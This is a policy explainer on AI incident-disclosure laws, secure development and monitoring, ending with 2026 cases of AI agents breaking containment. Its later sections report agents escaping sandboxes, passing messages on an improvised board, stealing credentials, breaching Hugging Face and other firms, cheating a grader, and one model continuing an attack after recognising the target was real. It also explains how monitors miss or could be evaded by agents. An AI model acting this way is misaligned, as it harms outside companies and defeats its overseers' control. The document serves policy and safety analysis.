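# Mandatory incident disclosure and other duties for AI developers beyond secure development

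## What is in dispute and which laws already apply

Incident disclosure means telling outsiders when something an organisation runs has gone wrong. Banks and airlines have long been legally required to do this. For companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), the duties are new, and many countries have none. An incident here is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a safety or security boundary, though each law uses its own narrower definition. Reporting means telling an authority, while disclosure also includes telling the people affected or the public.

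The dispute is mostly about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost everybody expects these companies to build their systems securely and monitor them. Whether the law should require more was a rather abstract question until July 2026, when OpenAI said that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had bypassed its internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. American lawmakers have been debating stronger controls ever since, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), a Reuters explainer by Merken and Scarcella.

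### Four steps, from secure development to outside control

The possible duties can be ordered so that each depends on the ones before it. For example, a developer can report an incident only if it has noticed it.

The most basic duty is secure development, meaning the engineering measures that protect a model, its code, its data and its test environments while the company builds and runs it. A standard example is preventing theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. This protection takes engineers' time and slows the developer's work, but the developer also gets most of the benefit, since weights are expensive to produce and competitors would like to have them. Developers therefore have much of the motive they need even without a law.

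The next duty is monitoring, which uses automatic and human checks on what a model does to detect misuse, malfunction or unauthorised action. Security measures can fail without anyone noticing, and monitoring lets the developer find out, though the findings stay inside the company. The developer again pays, here for staff and computing, and users may lose some privacy if people review what they typed.

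When a developer discloses a failure to an authority, the authority can warn other developers or notice a pattern that no single developer could see. The developer that discloses risks lawsuits, bad press and leaked trade secrets, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so a developer that follows its own interest will probably disclose less than the public would want. Taxpayers also have to pay for staff who can read the reports and know how to act on them.

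The strictest controls are independent audits, conditions on release, and powers to halt a model. They take some decisions away from the developer. The developer pays the auditor, and delays affect both the developer and its customers. If an official halts a harmless model, everyone who would have used it loses its benefits.

Stricter duties have less support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine American, European and industry frameworks up to June 2026. Eight call for security measures, and many, though not all, include incident reporting. Legislators have sometimes added compulsory third-party evaluation to a bill and removed it within months. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. None of the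 newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include that duty. This record is weak evidence about which measures would work, because it shows what could pass, and AI companies had a say in that.

### Three positions

One camp would legally require only secure development and monitoring and leave other duties voluntary. Its best argument is that regulators may not know enough about a new technology to regulate it well. The International Center for Law & Economics holds that regulators should step in only to correct a demonstrated market failure, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. When they know little about a technology, it argues, prescriptive rules often do more harm than good, and there is value in waiting to learn. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts the state laws on frontier developers among the "misguided mandates" in its *AI Policy Contagion*,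 and it put New York's on a list of ten bad state policies that it calls the "AI Terrible Ten". This camp can also point out that twenty leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them to. The argument about limited knowledge is strongest against rules that prescribe how to build a model. It applies less clearly to a duty to report, because reports supply the information that regulators lack.

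Supporters of mandatory disclosure point out that developers know far more about their models than governments do. California's legislature acknowledged that voluntary frameworks were already industry practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", according to the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Support for mandatory disclosure crosses the usual political lines. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. The libertarian Reason Foundation also argued in favor of California's law, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Other supporters of disclosure think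 such laws are too narrow. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent incident reporting that also covers AI agents and openly available models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that openly available models, run locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A law that applies only to frontier developers might not cover such a case.

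A third group thinks disclosure is useful but far from sufficient. A report is the developer's own account of its failure. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. Reports also tend to arrive after the event, when it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the technology is too consequential for a laissez-faire approach, and offers a blueprint for federal rules. This position faces two difficulties. First, auditors of AI developers are scarce. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote annual audits into a draft of SB 53 in 2025, it delayed their start until 2030 so that the profession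 could grow. Second, the gap in knowledge that motivates disclosure also makes it harder to trust an official's judgement about when to stop a model.

### "Trust but verify"

California has responded to this dispute with a compromise. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is based on what the group called an ethos of "trust but verify". The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 is an attempt to turn those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

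In the trusting half, the developer, which has the expertise, designs its own methods for managing catastrophic risk and publishes them in a framework, which the law then requires it to follow. The verifying half gives others ways to check on the developer. The developer must report certain incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees who raise the alarm.

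Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in bad policies, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that mainly generates evidence is a way to act without yet choosing. The Carnegie writers do not think California has finished the job. They want stronger capacity for evaluating models, and they want the state to make sure that enough information about serious incidents actually reaches it. (One of them has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

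SB 53 as enacted relies more on trust in developers than on verification. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before the final text. Large developers must now disclose the extent to which third parties took part in their risk assessments, but the law does not require them to involve any.

### The laws in December 2026

| Regime | Adopted | Whom it covers | Status |
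|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations); extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Frontier developers, with key definitions aligned to California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Frontier developers; extra duties for large ones | Most provisions from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
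| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Act 2024; Code 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice from 10^25 operations | In force; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| United States, federal | None | No general duty to disclose | Drafts only |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets duties for two tiers of company. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the events that qualify involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Internal use means a developer's use of its own model before or without release, including in training and testing. The statute encourages but does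 not require reports about models below the frontier threshold. The legislators acknowledged that such models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that she complained the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Law firms differ on how closely the two now match. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states, while Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier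 AI Models* (2026) treats some other provisions as a marked departure. One difference is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules, so the duties there may grow without a new statute.

The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, copies most of its content from the other two but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. No other state imposes this duty, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Only three states have acted, but developers will sell and run the same models across the country, so lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine conclude in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three have in effect set a national compliance standard.

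According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the EU AI Act's safety requirements bind any frontier company that trained a model with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and deployed it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Such a company must report any "serious incident", the EU's own category, to that office. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act. The European rules also cover more kinds of harm than the American ones, including violations of rights and damage to the environment. A frontier developer active in both markets in December 2026 is therefore subject to two incident-reporting regimes, California's and the EU's, and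 two more are about to start.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Merken and Scarcella describe general rules that cover some incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident that it judges material to investors. All fifty states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach and no harm to investors or consumers, may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone.

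The federal government intervenes in other ways. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to models before release. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Oddly, federal officials sometimes restrict models even though there is no federal disclosure requirement, which would be a milder step.

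Congress may fill the gap, and may also override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, reads the draft as essentially a federal version of the California, New York and Illinois regime, with additions. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Senate negotiators have a draft of their own that goes further, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override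 state AI laws. California and New York have prepared for a milder outcome by allowing their agencies to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. California requires the federal standard to be at least substantially equivalent.

### How rare the duty is elsewhere

Outside the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, binding duties of this kind barely exist. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the primary legal texts of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by their definition. Of the 105 provision records they tagged to serious incident reporting, 78 were confirmed absences, meaning they looked for a rule and established that there was none.

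The 78 records include several per jurisdiction, so they do not translate into a share of countries. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law imposes one in two of them, France and Germany. Counting the other 27 records somewhat overstates existing reporting duties, because they include recommendations and plans for reporting systems that do not yet operate. Only nine provisions address the company that provides the AI, and only three of those, all in EU law, are binding and in force.

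Some governments have addressed AI but done little on incident reporting. Britain and Australia each have more than forty provisions across the four areas that the study examined, but only two each on incident reporting. South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample besides the EU to have passed binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, yet its AI statute creates no channel for reporting incidents. A voluntary guideline asks financial companies to report them to their supervisor, and in mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notification that might close part of the gap. Several other governments route AI incidents through systems built for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime. Schwab and colleagues point out that under such systems an AI failure may trigger no duty at all, however severe its consequences, if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service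 and involves no suspicious payment.

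## What secure development and monitoring require, and where they stop

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for technical standards, has published a fairly detailed description of secure AI development. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), usually called SP 800-218A, adds tasks specific to AI models to an existing federal framework for writing secure software.

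Much of the advice concerns access to the model. Developers should keep the weights apart from the training data, allow only indirect access to the weights, consider barring all human access, and watch continuously for tampering. Where the risk justifies it, they should add encryption, require several people to approve access, or keep the weights on machines with no network connection. They should also check training data for signs of poisoning (examples planted to make the model misbehave), test every model for vulnerabilities, and test it again after retraining.

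The guide also covers some monitoring. Booth and colleagues added a high-priority task, missing from the general framework, to continuously watch the development environment and raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. They also want developers to set criteria for when to stop using a model or go back to an earlier version.

The guide covers only cybersecurity risk and excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. It calls for developers to have a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, but none of its tasks involves reporting an incident to an authority. It is also, in its own words, "not a checklist to follow", and each organisation is expected to adapt or omit items according to risk, cost and feasibility. That is sensible engineering advice, but it makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the guide, because a company that skipped half the tasks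 could say it had judged them irrelevant.

### Whether anyone has to follow it

The guide is voluntary outside government, but the general framework beneath it had some legal force for a while. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that federal agencies had to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using certain products. In it, the producer attested to following a set of practices drawn from the framework.

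The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Each agency now decides whether to ask for the statement.

Defence procurement and California's SB 53 could still make practices of this kind binding on some developers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the annual defence act, requires a security framework for AI contractors that draws on NIST's publications and gives priority to the most capable systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the framework will cover AI that the Department of Defense acquires, including source code and model weights, and the department will impose it on contractors through its procurement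 rules. SB 53 holds large frontier developers to their own published frameworks, so a developer that included the NIST practices in its framework would probably have to follow them.

Otherwise, no general US rule requires AI developers to follow SP 800-218A. Almost everyone expects developers to meet this minimum, but the law mostly does not require it, which complicates the claim that the law need not go beyond it.

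### The Key Practices of October 2026

SP 800-218A mainly protects the model from people who might steal or corrupt it. By 2026 governments also had to consider protecting other people's systems from the model. In October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on this, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write AI.) The guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It covers control incidents, in which an agent breaches the limits set for it without being told to by its operator or an attacker.

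The ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages: Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report. The two Prepare practices cover technical controls and staff readiness.

Most of the technical controls restrict what an agent can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. Where possible, it can contact only network addresses on an approved list, and any traffic it needs to send goes through a gateway that the developer monitors. Agents should run on single-use infrastructure and communicate with each other only through intended channels, so they cannot coordinate without permission. The developer should also look for ways an agent could keep itself running. The agencies single out copying the model's weights and running a model where nobody is monitoring it.

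Other controls are designed for when some of these restrictions fail. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers therefore need a way to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. They also need a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that carries out the response automatically, because an agent can take many steps before a person reads the first alert. Before relying on these controls, developers should have both people and AI systems attack them, but should use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

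The developer prepares staff by writing criteria for rating the severity of incidents and near misses and by running drills. It also opens a channel for outsiders to report incidents, since the victim of an agent's break-in may notice it before the developer does.

The Detect stage also has two practices: monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. The second is necessary because a monitor can have bugs, somebody can forget to connect it to a new system, and a capable agent might find a way to disable or get around it. A lack of alarms is therefore reassuring only if the developer has recently checked that the monitor would have raised one.

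The remaining stages cover what to do after detection, including notifying the government. Three federal agencies thus treat reporting as part of handling an incident properly, but do not require it.

### How monitoring works

A large AI service handles far more activity than people could read, so developers monitor it in layers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe the usual arrangement for models already in use:

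1. Filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check what goes into the model and what comes out, in real time. They have to be fast because the user is waiting.
2. Slower classifiers look again at the interactions that the first layer flagged. They can use more computing because nobody is waiting for them.
3. Offline monitors go through the accumulated logs at intervals and look for failures that the real-time layer may not be able to detect.
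4. People examine the alerts, discard the false alarms, decide how severe the rest are, and pass them to whoever has to respond.

One layer of monitoring is not enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents take ten million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A fast classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. That produces about 10,000 alerts, nine of them real, which is too many for a human team to review. A slower classifier then checks these alerts, keeping nine in ten of the real ones and dismissing 99% of the false ones. The team gets about 108 alerts, eight of them real, and can probably read them all. But two dangerous actions have got through, and only the later search of the logs might find them. The company could make the first classifier more sensitive, but that would also increase false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues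 think this balance may become harder to maintain as AI systems grow.

Developers also monitor their own internal use of models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses probes to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

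### What monitoring misses

One of the few published measurements of what monitors miss comes from generative AI cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure is useful but an imperfect guide to how often monitors would miss agents that exceed their limits, because an agent may try to hide what it does, unlike a faulty server. It also excludes incidents that neither monitors nor people detected, so the share that monitors miss could be larger.

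Better classifiers would not close some of the gaps. The signs of an incident may be spread across a cloud provider, a partner company and an application built on the model, so no one company sees them all. If an incident harms many people slightly, the developer may learn of it only when some of them complain. Better logs would help, but they contain what users typed, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data. They also point out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

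Monitors may also be too similar to the agents they monitor. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and developers often build them from their own internal models. If the system that searches the logs shares a blind spot with the classifier that first missed an action, the search will probably miss it too. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test whether its monitors cover every internal use, would catch a rogue agent, and can be trusted. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The weakness they describe is real, though they have an interest in the proposal because they do this work themselves.

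The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. AISI gave the same warning in its May report on loss of oversight.

### The case for requiring only this

Someone who wants the law to stop at secure development and monitoring can accept all of these limits and still have a good argument.

Secure development can stop harm before it happens. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack another company over it, whereas a report that reaches the government days after an attack does not help the first victim. Writing the report also often falls to the engineers who understand what went wrong, and they have little time to spare during an incident. On this view, a legislator who can ask developers for only one thing should ask for better containment.

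Engineers can check whether a safeguard works, for example by trying to open a forbidden connection from inside a test environment and seeing whether it fails. Deciding whether an event meets a legal definition of catastrophic risk is much harder, and two honest lawyers could disagree about it. Secure development also tends to leave evidence. Lipner, who heads the software industry body SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that an organisation with a mature security programme will almost certainly meet NIST's general framework and produce records as part of it.

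Voluntary guidance is also flexible. Developers can adapt SP 800-218A to their own risks, so a small firm can begin with the tasks that matter most to it. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute. NIST released a draft update of the general framework in December 2025 and allowed about six weeks for comments. The technical answers are still changing, so even a government body that wants developers to do much more may prefer voluntary guidance. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes practices that the institute considers urgent, but AISI is not seeking to make them mandatory. It wants to develop them with industry first, so that they could later inform formal standards.

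The point about small firms is a weak objection to the American state laws, which apply only to developers above a very high computing threshold. The point about prevention is stronger, but it is mostly a reason to put secure development first. A developer can contain its agents and also report when containment fails. Developers would have to choose between the two only if reporting took a lot of effort away from security, and a short notice to an authority probably would not.

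### Failures nobody foresaw

The usual objection to the minimum, that engineers can guard only against failures they have thought of, has some merit. SP 800-218A recommends that developers model known types of threat, and the Key Practices call for planned responses to defined scenarios. Sidhu and colleagues argue that real use produces failures that earlier assessments cannot anticipate. AISI says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge earlier, during development.

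Least privilege works without anyone predicting what an agent will try, so the objection does not apply to every safeguard. An agent that cannot reach the payroll system cannot misuse it, whatever its reasons. But people may be wrong to believe that the agent cannot reach it, because a configuration file is old or a piece of software has an undiscovered flaw, and the agencies expect agents to look for such weaknesses. Broad restrictions therefore reduce surprises without eliminating them, and somebody still has to decide what happens after one.

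### Whether outsiders can tell

A customer or a neighbouring company cannot see inside a developer's test environment, so it has to take the developer's word that the safeguards exist. Since January 2026, American agencies have had no general duty to ask developers for a written attestation. The software industry had not objected much to providing one. Lipner says SAFECode did not find the attestation especially burdensome, and its main concern was that the government had picked only a subset of the framework's practices.

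*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines seven American systems for making companies meet security standards in industries such as nuclear, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Some AI companies have made voluntary security commitments, but the researchers think competitive pressure and inconsistent practice raise doubts about relying on them. A developer that delays a model for a month to rebuild its test environment bears all the losses from the delay, and a rival that skips the work may reach customers first. Each company might therefore be reluctant to go first, even if it would prefer that all of them did the work.

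The RAND team compared four ways of strengthening security:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success at limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for sale to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | High |

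These are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has measured how the four approaches affect AI developers. But the judgements fit the reasoning about competition, and Mitch and colleagues take the costs of regulation seriously, saying that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. They write that government-led rules may be warranted if decision-makers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if decision-makers think the risk is smaller.

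In the RAND study, all three approaches that enforce common standards include incident reporting, which the study lists alongside audits or scans as a way to verify compliance. Besides recording a harm, a report can show outsiders that a safeguard was missing or did not work. Without reports or inspections, a law requiring secure development would be hard to enforce until a failure became public some other way.

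### Whether other developers learn anything

A developer that finds a flaw in its own safeguards and fixes it without telling anyone has met the minimum, but its competitors may have the same flaw. According to Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, this is more likely with AI than with ordinary software because weaknesses in AI are generally not specific to one model. An evasion attack, in which someone alters an input to change a model's output, may work against any model that accepts inputs of that kind. Of nine databases of such cases that Bieringer and colleagues compared, only three take submissions directly from people who know of a case, and five rely on public material such as research papers and press coverage.

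Developers sometimes disclose problems without a legal duty to do so. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company will investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways, and OpenAI published six reports with it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, covers incident response and disclosure under a separate heading from safeguards and monitoring.

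Learning may not require a formal report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), prepared for a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continuously exchange safety knowledge so that everyone can learn from it. Incident reporting is a company's formal notice to an authority about one qualifying event. Opponents of a reporting duty can reasonably argue that information sharing does more to prevent incidents, and that engineers will speak more freely when no regulator is listening.

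The developer chooses what to share, and other developers cannot tell what it left out. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing six reports, but readers cannot know whether it withheld others. A competitor could publish none and still meet the minimum.

### A secure-build law with a reporting duty

EU law already combines security requirements with reporting duties, though not specifically for AI. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". The category includes hardware such as baby monitors and smartwatches, as well as apps and computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that malicious actors are currently exploiting and incidents that severely affect a product's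 security.

*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. Once the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available; for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification.

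The manufacturer files one report on a single platform, and the report goes to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA. The national team forwards it without delay to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, unless exceptional circumstances justify waiting. Unlike the bare minimum, this process informs authorities of a flaw that one company finds, so they can protect the other people exposed to it.

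The Act is good evidence that a legislature can treat secure development and reporting as parts of one duty. It is too early to tell whether the combination works, because the reporting duty is less than three months old.

It is also unclear how far the duty applies to AI. ENISA describes it in terms of products and does not mention AI models. An AI application that people install on a computer or phone seems to be covered because it is a computer program. A model that only the developer's staff use is not for sale in the EU, so an incident during internal testing would probably not be covered.

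Even for a product on the market, the two triggers fit attacks on the product better than misconduct by it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's network without instructions to do so. Perhaps no malicious actor exploited a vulnerability in the agent, and the agent's own security may be intact. The manufacturer could then conclude that it did not have to report the break-in under the Act.

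## The incidents of 2026 that tested these safeguards

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's network without anyone telling them to. By October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had described cases in which agents acted against outsiders, mostly during tests. All three organisations had safeguards, so these cases are some of the best evidence on whether secure development and monitoring are enough. The evidence is weaker because most of it comes from the organisations whose safeguards failed.

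### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It said it did not know which model was behind the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring had caught the intrusion earlier that week, and it had fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. It had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

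On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had been using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack. To see their full ability, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products.

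The main safeguard was therefore containment. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet. They could install software only through an internal OpenAI server. A security tool also monitored the research network for suspicious activity.

The agents found flaws in that server and reached the internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test, and they found login credentials that some of its users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of its servers. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer the test asked for by cheating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They kept going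 because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found it, but this did not raise their score.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company found out. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside the company's network, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public a day later.

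OpenAI's alert went off eight days after the break-in began. By then, the victim had detected the attack, contained it and published an account.

### What OpenAI had seen before

The August report also revealed that OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem well before the breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on the software server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

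On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised them that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with fixes and reported the flaw to the vendor. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

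OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the message board was. One team had seen something alarming in May, but the people deciding in July whether to restart the tests were apparently not fully informed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

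Agents in a separate training run had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May to create files and a small web application on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July breach.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI mentioned none of these earlier events. It said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which was true of the 19 July alert, but it did not disclose that staff had let a suspicious run continue in June. A fuller account came out five weeks later, on the same day as an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their findings made the breach look larger. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000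 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

In September, OpenAI and outside researchers also disclosed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. That total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately provoked their models, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. But many were still unknown to the public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review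 had been slower than it wanted.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's July statement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July it began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details.

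In each case, Claude was doing an exercise that asked it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it applies to its public models, though the models kept their safety training. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection.

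In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, the model broke into the company's systems, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, before the registry's automatic defences removed it. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

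Anthropic told Irregular and tried to notify the three companies on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

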